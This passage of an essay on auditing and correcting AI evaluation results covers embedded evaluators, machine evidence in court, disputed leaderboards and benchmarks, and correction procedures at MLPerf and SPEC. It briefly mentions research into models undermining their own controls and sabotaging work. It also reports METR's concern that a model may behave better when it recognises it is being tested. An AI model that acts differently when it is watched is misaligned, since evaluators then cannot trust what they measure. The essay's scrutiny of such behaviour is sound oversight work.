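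Other evaluators have weaker terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's rules bar developers from using redactions to hide unfavourable findings, but a refusal to approve publication could also hide them. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

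Anthropic's choice of Accenture is harder to reconcile with its own criterion that an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it could still lose business by publishing an unwelcome finding.

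OpenAI announced narrower arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to contract research than to an audit.

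Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

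If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, the rule stops Apollo from publishing a rumour as a finding and makes clear who vouches for the information. But if no record of that week survives, the rule also lets OpenAI keep the details out of the report. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but perhaps not what.

Critics argue that this falls well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also says assessors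 can ask to speak to staff the company hasn't approved in advance.

Formal access is also of little use if employees are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever side is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

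### Laboratory machines in court

US courts have long had to decide who answers for a result that comes partly from a machine. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors relied on sworn certificates in which laboratory analysts identified a substance as cocaine. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the certificates were testimony, so the defendant had a right to question the analysts.

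*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) concerned a blood alcohol test by a gas chromatograph, a machine that separates and measures the substances in a sample. The analyst who had signed the report was on unpaid leave, so the prosecution called a colleague who hadn't taken part in the test. New Mexico's highest court allowed this because it thought the absent analyst had merely copied down the machine's number. The US Supreme Court disagreed, again by five to four. The analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal intact, that he had followed the procedure and that nothing had affected the sample. The machine's output could not confirm any of this, and the colleague had not seen it.

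The operator of an evaluation harness is in a similar position. The log may show 62 passes, but only someone who knows how the run was set up can say whether that run was the first attempt or the twentieth.

The Court left open what should happen if prosecutors offer only the machine's raw output. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court had held that such data are statements of the machine, not of its operators, so the defendant had no human witness to confront. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth argued that some machines are the source of a claim, and that questioning the programmer or operator may reveal little because neither may know why the machine produced it. She proposed other safeguards, such as letting the opposing side try different inputs in the software before trial.

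A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would deal with part of this problem. Under the original wording, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability requirements for expert testimony. That wording exempted basic scientific instruments. Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording would distinguish programs that draw inferences from those that only store files.

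The committee responsible for the rule decided in May 2026 not to advance it for now. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a new draft that covers only artificial intelligence. Someone who offers an AI system's output as evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A court could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances, and the opposing side would have to receive reasonable notice.

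The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports this objection and the committee's plan for a small conference in autumn 2026. The committee is concerned that the existing rules don't clearly apply when a witness "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version would need more than three years to take effect.

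The comparison between courts and AI evaluation has limits. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence or compel a witness to appear, but the buyer of Model M can't compel the developer to do anything. A laboratory can check a chromatograph with samples of known alcohol content, whereas an evaluator has no such standard for how misleading a customer note is. The prosecutor in a criminal case usually didn't build the chromatograph, but an AI developer may have built the system under test, the judge model and the software that monitors both.

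AI evaluators have one advantage over laboratories, which may use up a blood sample when they test it. Anyone with the log and access to the same version of a judge model can repeat or vary the test as often as they like. This resembles the testing Roth wanted for machines in court, and it can reveal more than questioning the model's operator.

### Whether a judge model can make a judgement

The best reason to credit a judge model with a judgement is that often nobody else has made one. If it labels Model M's note to a customer as misleading and no person has read the note, attributing that opinion to the evaluator's staff would be false. The model may also be better than the staff at spotting errors. Roth's argument that a machine can be the source of a claim also applies, since the people who wrote the judge's instructions couldn't have predicted its verdict on every note.

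A judge model can be the source of a claim without standing behind it. Someone who stands behind a claim can defend it, withdraw it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. A judge model can write a defence on request, but it may write an equally fluent one for the opposite verdict. It can't retract a published score or compensate a customer, and its provider may replace it before anyone finds a mistake. The people who chose the judge can defend or retract the score and compensate the customer, so they should answer for the judge's use.

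They can still stand behind the result without claiming to agree with every verdict. Once they have measured the judge's error rates on a labelled sample, they can vouch for an estimate of how many of the 10,000 notes are misleading, but not for the claim that a particular note is misleading until someone has read it. If the developer disputes that note, a person has to look at it, because an average error rate can't show whether the judge was right about that note.

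In summer 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit organisation spent six days at OpenAI investigating the company after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators' report disclosed that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. The investigators named on the report can vouch for how they used the agents and for what they checked themselves, but not for every transcript that only an agent had read.

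## What a challenge to a result has to show

Suppose the buyer of Model M disputes the developer's 62%. The buyer has to say which step between the run and the announcement went wrong, because saying only that the score looks too high gives the developer nothing to check. Each step calls for different evidence, and the buyer may not be able to get it.

| What the challenger attacks | Example | Evidence that would settle it | Who usually has it |
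|---|---|---|---|
| Record | "You left out the runs that failed" | The original log, an early hash of it, a list of all runs | The operator |
| Item | "Nobody could solve this task as described" | The task, its tests and a demonstration of the fault | The benchmark's authors, or everyone if the items are public |
| Grader | "The tests reject a correct repair" | The model's output, the grader's input and the rule | The operator and the benchmark's authors |
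| Ruling | "You counted copied repairs as passes" | The transcripts, the rule and the date someone wrote it | The analyst |
| Configuration | "You allowed more steps than customers get" | The settings, software versions and host | The operator and the host |
| Attribution | "You tested a different model from the one you sell" | Version identifiers or hashes of both models | The developer |
| Inference | "These tasks don't show that it can work unsupervised" | The developer's argument, and results from real use | The publisher and its customers |

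An outsider can often prove without help that a public test item is faulty, but can rarely prove that an operator left runs out of the record. Many challengers start by rerunning the evaluation, but a different score doesn't identify the faulty step and may be due to chance.

### When a rerun refutes a score

Say an outside tester gets 52% from Model M on a fresh set of 100 similar items. The two samples are independent, so the standard error of the difference is:

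√( 0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100 ) ≈ 0.070

The ten-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. If only the items and the random variation between runs had changed, a gap at least this large would still appear about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the rerun neither refutes nor confirms the 62%. With about 190 items on each side, the same gap would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

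A rerun on the developer's own 100 items is stronger evidence, because neither side can have drawn an easier set. The tester can compare the runs item by item with McNemar's test, which sets aside the items on which they agree. That leaves b items that only the developer's run passed and c items that only the tester's run passed. If the two set-ups were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and b − c would have a standard error of about √(b + c).

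| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs passed | 48 | 32 |
| Only the developer's run passed (b) | 14 | 30 |
| Only the tester's run passed (c) | 4 | 20 |
| Both runs failed | 34 | 18 |
| Gap in standard errors | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven | 3% | 20% |

Both columns give 62% and 52%, so readers can't tell from the published percentages how strong the evidence is. In the right-hand column, the runs agree about as often as two unrelated runs would, so pairing the items does not strengthen the evidence.

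Repeated runs can make the comparison even more precise. If Model M solves 24 of the items half the time and gets the same result on the rest every time, the difference between two of its runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × 24 × 0.25) ≈ 3.5 points, so a ten-point gap would be almost three standard deviations.

Even a gap this large shows only that something other than chance separated the runs. To refute the developer's figure, the tester has to match the developer's configuration, including the step limit. A matching score doesn't prove the figure is correct, because faulty tests will reject the same correct repairs in both runs. Reruns are also poor at exposing selective reporting. If the developer published the best of 20 runs, a single rerun would score only a few points lower on average, which looks like chance.

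### The Leaderboard Illusion

Selection was the main issue in a dispute over Chatbot Arena, LMArena's site where people vote between unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used records of about two million of these "battles" to argue that the site favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena, now called Arena, answered the paper claim by claim.

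The first claim was that a few preferred companies could test many models in private and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the launch of Llama 4 and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many as the system had room for. It said it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Arena didn't dispute the 27 Meta variants, and it promised to say explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Someone would need Arena's correspondence with smaller developers to find out whether they knew this.

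The second claim was that this selection inflates scores. Suppose a developer submits several identical models, and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score will exceed the true one by about 1.5σ for 10 models, 1.9σ for 20 and 2.2σ for 50. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in its main text. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles.

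Arena objected that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and determined the answer. The formula supports this objection, because the two figures imply spreads of about 65 and 27 points. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to an error of only 5 points. Arena also said that the bias disappears as new votes arrive.

But the 11 points account only for luck. Variants also differ in how much voters really like them, and Arena thinks it's good if its site helps developers find their best model. A variant chosen from 27 may be better liked without being better at anything else, while a rival that submitted one model had no such choice. New votes won't remove that advantage. They also can't correct a released model's score if a different model earned the votes, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. The scores of Meta's 27 variants would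 show how much the company gained, but outsiders don't have them.

In a small experiment on the site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap; the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But Singh and colleagues only needed to show that a developer could keep the higher of two noisy scores, which at this level of noise raises the score by about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain all of that difference.

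The dispute over unequal data was partly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and that 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, and that the lower figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download. Singh and colleagues counted those separately, as open-weight models, at 29.7%. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Neither total contradicts the estimate for Google and OpenAI. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

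Extra data matters if developers can train on it. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the Arena. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, the versions' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Accuracy on the MMLU exam didn't improve. Arena objected that the experiment didn't show a gain among human voters, because a judge model grades Arena-Hard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the Arena-Hard and Arena rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. Putting the three versions on the site would have tested directly whether human voters preferred the ones trained on more Arena data.

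The last claim, about the removal of models, was that 205 of 243 public models had, without notice, almost stopped appearing in battles. Singh and colleagues found that the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The removal rate was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight ones and 89% for fully open-source ones, a modest difference compared with the number of unannounced removals. Arena didn't contest these counts and promised to mark retired models clearly.

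Removals can distort the ranking because the site compares models that never met. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model i has a strength πᵢ and:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the site's operators can infer that A would beat C, but only if the kind of question stays the same. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, so a multilingual model that left early would not benefit from the change in its ranking. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order. They chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how badly it affected the real leaderboard.

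LMArena later changed how it calculates scores. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. This helps with unequal sampling, but it can't supply votes on new questions for a model that has left. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the site's policy, adopts some of the paper's five recommendations:

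| Recommendation | Later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including private ones | Not adopted: developers may still withdraw an unreleased model, and they get its results privately |
| Set a public limit on private variants | No fixed number, only the system's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Sample models fairly | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
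| List every removed model | Public list of retired models |

Arena also marks the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

In mid-2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind its public leaderboard from 1 July, so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. By September, it promised only "a fraction" of the site's data in its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025).

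### Four disputed items in EVMbench

The Arena dispute was hard to settle because the operator had most of the evidence, but anyone could inspect the evidence in a dispute over EVMbench. This benchmark tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit faults in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released it in February 2026, with 120 faults from 40 earlier audits. On 2 March, the smart contract auditor OpenZeppelin (2026) claimed that four of the faults labelled "high severity" can't be exploited.

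According to one item, a trader can cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. OpenZeppelin points out that the first cancellation erases the order's recorded owner, and the program does not cancel orders without an owner. Another item relies on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to a huge number, but the contract's version of its programming language stops the transaction instead.

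Anyone can test these claims by running the described attacks on a copy of the contract. If the second cancellation fails, the item is wrong. OpenZeppelin doesn't have to prove that the contract is safe, because the item describes a particular attack. When an item is invalid, an agent that invents the double refund gets credit, and an agent that correctly rules it out loses a point.

OpenZeppelin says four such errors are enough to reorder a leaderboard. They make up 3.3% of the 120 faults, so if every fault counts equally, they could reverse a narrow lead but not a wide one. OpenZeppelin checked only part of the benchmark, so the overall error rate could be higher or lower.

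OpenZeppelin also objected to the inference drawn from the score. Most of the audits were public before the tested models finished training, so the models may have remembered faults instead of finding them. This is plausible but harder to prove, because a model's exposure to a report doesn't show that the report changed its answer. A test on faults discovered after training would be better evidence. OpenZeppelin has its own AI security work to promote, which is a good reason to check its claims, but whether the attack on the contract works doesn't depend on who predicted the result.

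### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can also accept most of the data and reject the argument built on it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey with 16 respondents. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 respondents could have chosen it even if they thought the chance was 40%.

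Five of the participants gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR warned that following up only the more worrying answers could bias the result, although it had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. METR also argued that full automation is the wrong test, because research could still accelerate dangerously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

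METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science. A challenge to an inference can therefore succeed even if the conclusion is true, because the challenger only has to show that the published evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

METR also found one error in the record. One of the five people had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 of 16. METR learned this from non-public material that Anthropic had shared, and readers of the risk report couldn't have discovered the error. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and dropped the point from its updated review. However, it published both versions and recommends the original. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

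METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the same model might sabotage people's work. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. To answer this objection, Anthropic would have to measure how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, rather than rerun the same tests. METR recommended this kind of investigation.

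### Who should carry the burden of proof

The burden of proof seems to belong with whoever publishes a score, because the publisher has the logs. This argument assumes, among other things, that people who publish a score to influence others owe them reasons to believe it. That is hard to deny for a launch announcement, because the developer chose to make the claim and profits if buyers accept it. If the developer offers no evidence, the score may still be right, but nobody else is obliged to rely on it.

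The argument also depends on the logs containing the evidence. They do in most disputes about records, rulings and configurations, but OpenZeppelin needed only public code, and METR objected mainly to the wording of a survey. A challenger who can see a faulty item should have to show what is wrong with it.

This also depends on the publisher having the logs and being able to share them, which is often not the case. A company that compiles other people's scores has no logs, and an outside evaluator may have promised the developer to keep its logs confidential. Whoever controls a log should have to produce it, and a publisher without one should say whose result it is repeating.

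The weakest premise is that the publisher can produce the evidence cheaply. Sending one log takes little work if somebody saved it, but releasing thousands of agent transcripts takes much more because someone has to redact them first. Gated access makes it safer to share dangerous material, but somebody still has to pay the people who read it.

Some challengers will also act in bad faith. In an afternoon, a rival could file a separate objection to each of Model M's 62 passes and leave the developer with weeks of work. A strict rule would hurt small evaluators most. If a non-profit group reported that a model had a dangerous ability, the developer could exhaust the group's budget with demands for evidence.

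These costs are a good reason to ask the challenger for something specific first, such as a rerun with matched settings, a faulty test item, or a conflict between two published figures. The publisher should then have to show the relevant part of the record to the public or to an independent reader. If it refuses, readers should treat the score as unsupported. When people questioned Llama 4's ranking, LMArena went further and released more than 2,000 battle results for public review (Willison, 2025).

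Challengers should have to show less at the start when they can see less of the evaluation. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the company announced with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted. No outsider could point to a faulty item, so OpenAI should carry the whole burden of proof. Ganhotra would go further and require every leaderboard score to come with an audit trail, before anyone objects.

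The response to a challenge should also depend on the stakes. If a developer cites a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release, a specific and unanswered challenge should delay the release, because a mistake would harm other people. An unanswered challenge to a chat leaderboard score calls for at most a warning beside the score.

Challengers also need evidence of their own when they claim more than that a result is unsupported. Singh and colleagues quantified the effect of private testing, so they had to give readers evidence for their figure. The buyer of Model M can say that the 62% is unsupported once the developer refuses to show its settings. To say that the 62% is false, the buyer has to publish its own settings and item scores, and the developer can then ask to see the buyer's logs.

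## Procedures for correcting, disputing and withdrawing results

Suppose the buyer's challenge succeeds and the developer of Model M accepts that something was wrong with its 62% result. By then, the figure may also appear on two leaderboards and in a customer's purchasing report. The developer has to decide what to do with the published figure, and everyone who used it needs to know whether their own work is still valid.

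| Action | What the publisher does | Example | Effect on earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes a mistake in the record | The step limit was 50, not 500 | Only work that used the wrong detail has to change |
| Supersession | Names a newer result as the one to use, and keeps the old one | A new run with repaired tests gives 68% | Others can still repeat old calculations, but new work should use the new result |
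| Retraction | Withdraws its support for the result and gives the reason | The harness ran the wrong model | Conclusions based on the result lose that support |
| Dispute notice | Records an objection without deciding whether it is right | The buyer says the tests reject correct repairs | Earlier work stands for now, but its authors should check whether it would survive if the objection is right |
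| Restatement | Recalculates a whole set of results by a changed method | The benchmark's operator regrades every model | Comparisons between old and new figures are no longer valid |

Retracting a result doesn't show that the opposite is true. If the developer's harness ran the wrong model, nobody yet knows how well Model M performs.

A faulty test usually calls for a restatement, because it may have affected every model. Suppose Model M passed 62 items and a rival passed 66. If Model M's developer finds six false fails among its results and corrects only those, Model M leads by 68 to 66. But the same tests may also have rejected five of the rival's correct repairs, and correcting those too would put the rival ahead by 71 to 68.

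### Every Eval Ever's permanent records

Nobody may alter the scores in an accepted Every Eval Ever record. Batzner and colleagues chose this rule because an edit would undermine any analysis that refers to the record. To fix a mistyped model name, for example, a contributor submits a new record. The old one stays in the repository with a `superseded_by` field pointing to the new one, which has a `preceded_by` field pointing back. The maintainers mark a record as retracted and add a brief reason, but don't delete it, if its source data were faulty or it was submitted by mistake.

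A researcher who averaged 500 scores in May can repeat the calculation in December, get the same answer, and then count how many of the 500 now carry a warning. But the researcher has to think to check, because the rules don't require anyone to notify people who have already used a record.

Two records can disagree without counting as an error. The validation software warns about likely duplicates but still accepts them. If users can't explain a conflict from the records alone, they can open a public issue. The maintainers may then ask for more information or mark a record as disputed or, if there is a clear error, as superseded. They don't decide which of two methodologically valid runs is correct.

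Batzner and colleagues illustrate this with an invented dispute. Someone submits an agent's results from a public leaderboard. The agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated version of the harness and that the current version gives lower scores. Another contributor wants to keep the original record because it was the authoritative public record at the time. Both sides agree about which version the leaderboard used, so more metadata wouldn't resolve the dispute. The maintainers keep the record, mark it as disputed with a link to the discussion, and invite the developers to submit a run with the current harness. They also note the outcome in the project's change log.

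The example is invented because the project had seen no real dispute by June 2026, and Batzner and colleagues call the procedure a proposal. A real dispute might expose weaknesses in it. The "disputed" mark goes in an optional field for miscellaneous details, so a program that collects only scores will miss it. The rules set no deadline, so a record could remain disputed for years. The maintainers also can't avoid judgement altogether, because they have to decide what counts as a clear error and which runs are methodologically valid.

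Evaluation Cards, the sister project that displays these results, takes a similar approach. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* promises a way to report errors from every record, and the project keeps versions of its corrections. It shows developers' and outsiders' results side by side, so a reader would see both the developer's 62% and the buyer's 49% for Model M.

### Objections before publication in MLPerf

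Other organisations do decide who is right when a result is disputed. MLPerf is a family of tests that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. SPEC (the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation) publishes benchmarks for computers in general. Accredited testing laboratories follow the standard ISO/IEC 17025.

| Procedure | Who decides | Deadlines | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
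| MLPerf, before publication | The companies that entered, by vote if they can't agree | Objections one week after submission; final results in the third week | Fix the entry, move it to the open division or withdraw it |
| MLPerf, after publication | A committee of at least four chairs | None stated | Case by case |
| SPEC | The benchmark's committee, with appeals to a steering committee and then the board | Usually two weeks for the first review | Correct or withdraw the result; after publication, replace its scores with "NC" |
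| ISO/IEC 17025 | The laboratory, through someone who didn't do the original work | None stated | Repeat the work, amend the report or recall it |

MLCommons, the industry association that runs MLPerf, publishes results in rounds, after the companies in each round have checked one another's entries. Under its May 2024 rules, every company must review at least one other entry, and an objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. In the rules' example schedule, the company concerned responds on the Monday after objections close, and the review committee makes its remaining decisions that Thursday. The results become public 26 days after submission.

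Rivals are good at finding each other's mistakes but have a reason to exaggerate them. MLCommons manages this through a "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest". Each company has one vote, even on objections to its own entry. Officials who haven't entered can vote only to break a tie, and if none will, a random number generator decides.

If the committee upholds an objection, the company can fix its entry. If the committee rejects the fix, it can ask the company to withdraw the entry or move it to the open division, which has looser rules. The committee may waive an error that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the competitors' ranking, on the understanding that the company will correct it next time.

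The threshold is higher after publication. A member can object to a published result only if it broke the rules and fixing it would lower performance by more than 5%. An error that inflated performance by 3% could therefore force a company to change its entry before publication, but would be too small to justify an objection afterward. If the committee of chairs thinks an objection deserves investigation, it appoints someone without a conflict of interest to write a short report, which must include the company's response.

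The early deadline has an advantage over any later procedure because nobody outside the round has relied on the result yet. But the committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, so a reader of the final table can't tell whether an entry passed without comment or survived by one vote. The committee's decisions also set no precedent.

Companies can also run MLPerf tests and publish the results themselves. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to disclose that these results are unverified. AI developers could easily add the label "unverified" to the scores they publish when they launch a model.

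### SPEC's "NC" mark

SPEC also reviews results before publishing them, usually over two weeks. The main reviewer shouldn't come from a company whose technology affected the result, and if that isn't practical, the committee should add more reviewers. A company that loses the committee's vote can appeal to the steering committee and then to SPEC's board. The steering committee normally has until the next review meeting to respond.

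If SPEC later finds that a published result broke the rules, it replaces every score on the page with "NC" (non-compliant) and adds the reason at the top. The company may add an approved explanation of what it has done about the problem, such as submitting a new result. SPEC never removes the page itself, so anyone who relied on the score can find out what went wrong, and nobody can copy the score from the page by mistake.

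When a company publishes a SPEC score on its own without marking it as an estimate, any SPEC member can demand the full details, and the company has 10 working days to provide them. The details become public as soon as SPEC receives them. The buyer of Model M has no comparable right to see the developer's settings.

SPEC's rules for its CPU 2026 benchmarks also cover products that change after testing. A company that tested a pre-release system must publish a new result if it learns that the finished product will be more than 1.75% slower. The original result then becomes non-compliant. If a later update slows a product already on sale, SPEC encourages a new result but doesn't require one. All components must reach the market within three months of publication.

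A comparable rule would have helped readers of several AI results. OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score for o3 months before releasing a different version of the model. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to publish a new score if the released version did noticeably worse under the same conditions. Meta's high LMArena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick would have become non-compliant after three months unless Meta had released that version.

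### The Intel compiler case

In February 2024, SPEC applied a milder remedy to thousands of results. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported that SPEC had added a note to results produced with an Intel compiler, which translates programs into processor instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number at more than 2,600. SPEC had ruled that the compiler sped up one test with an optimization that relied on prior knowledge of the test's code and data and would help few other programs. The investigation began with an internal audit, according to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*.

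SPEC didn't mark the results "NC", although Tom's Hardware described them as effectively invalidated. SPEC (2022) still shows the original scores of 542 and 557 for a Dell PowerEdge R760 server. In the attached note, SPEC says it "will no longer publish results using this optimization" and has kept this result for historical reference.

The 542 is the geometric mean of ten tests, so one inflated test has only a limited effect on it. If the optimization made the affected test 50% faster, the server's score without it would be:

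542 × (1 / 1.5)^(1/10) ≈ 520

That is a 4% drop, which wouldn't matter to a buyer comparing this server with one that scored 400 but could reverse a close ranking. A buyer who copies the 542 into a spreadsheet also loses the note. The milder remedy may still have been fairer to Dell, which ran the test but didn't write the compiler. But Dell answers for the result, because SPEC's disclaimer makes submitters responsible for the contents of their results pages.

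The Dell result had been public for about a year before the note appeared, too late to help anyone who bought servers during that year. SPEC's rules limit further damage by requiring comparisons that include non-compliant numbers to make clear which numbers comply. But this requirement doesn't obviously cover the Intel results, because SPEC never marked them "NC".

### Complaints and faulty work in testing laboratories

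ISO/IEC 17025 treats complaints separately from faulty work, because a customer may complain about a correct result and a laboratory may discover a mistake that no customer has noticed.

An accredited laboratory must have a documented process for complaints and describe it to any interested party who asks. It must establish whether the complaint concerns its own work, gather the evidence and, where possible, report the progress and outcome to the person who complained. Someone who wasn't involved in the original work must decide the outcome or review and approve it. This makes the decision more independent, but not fully, because that person may be a colleague.

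If the work was faulty, the laboratory must assess how serious the fault is and whether it affected earlier results. Where necessary, it must stop or repeat the work, withhold reports, notify the customer and recall what it has already delivered. A corrected report must identify what changed, and a complete new report must refer to the one it replaces.

AI evaluators could most usefully copy the duty to examine earlier results. Suppose an evaluator discovers that its harness has cut off long answers since a software update in March. It should correct the score that revealed the fault, check every other run since March, and tell the people who received those results. It can do this only if its logs record the harness version. The operator of a public leaderboard can't notify every reader, but can notify registered users and publish a list of affected scores.

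The standard doesn't set fixed deadlines for any of this. A single deadline would be hard to apply to both a blood test and a year-long study of concrete, but without one, a customer has little basis for a complaint when a laboratory is merely slow.

### Restatements by METR and ARC Prize

AI evaluators have already had to restate results. In March 2026 METR corrected its time-horizon calculations, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That change is small compared with the random uncertainty in the figures. For example, METR's later interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 5 to 40 hours under its standard rule. But a fault that inflates most recent results also distorts the trend, whereas random errors partly cancel out over many models.

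Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of eight hours. That is three doublings in 12 months, or one every four months. If a correction lowers only the later figure by 20%, to 6.4 hours, the doubling time becomes:

12 / log₂(6.4) ≈ 4.5 months

A forecast based on the old figures would therefore have to change, even if the forecaster did not need either model's exact horizon. Mixing old and new figures can also make an improvement look like a decline. If an older model's published horizon was 10 hours and its corrected one is 8, a new model with a horizon of 9 hours is better than the older model but appears worse when compared with the uncorrected figure.

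ARC Prize rescored ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games, in April 2026. In the March version of its paper, the best score by a frontier model was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April version, it was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Statements that Google's model led the benchmark therefore needed correcting, but statements that frontier models could do almost nothing on it did not, because both scores are below 1%.

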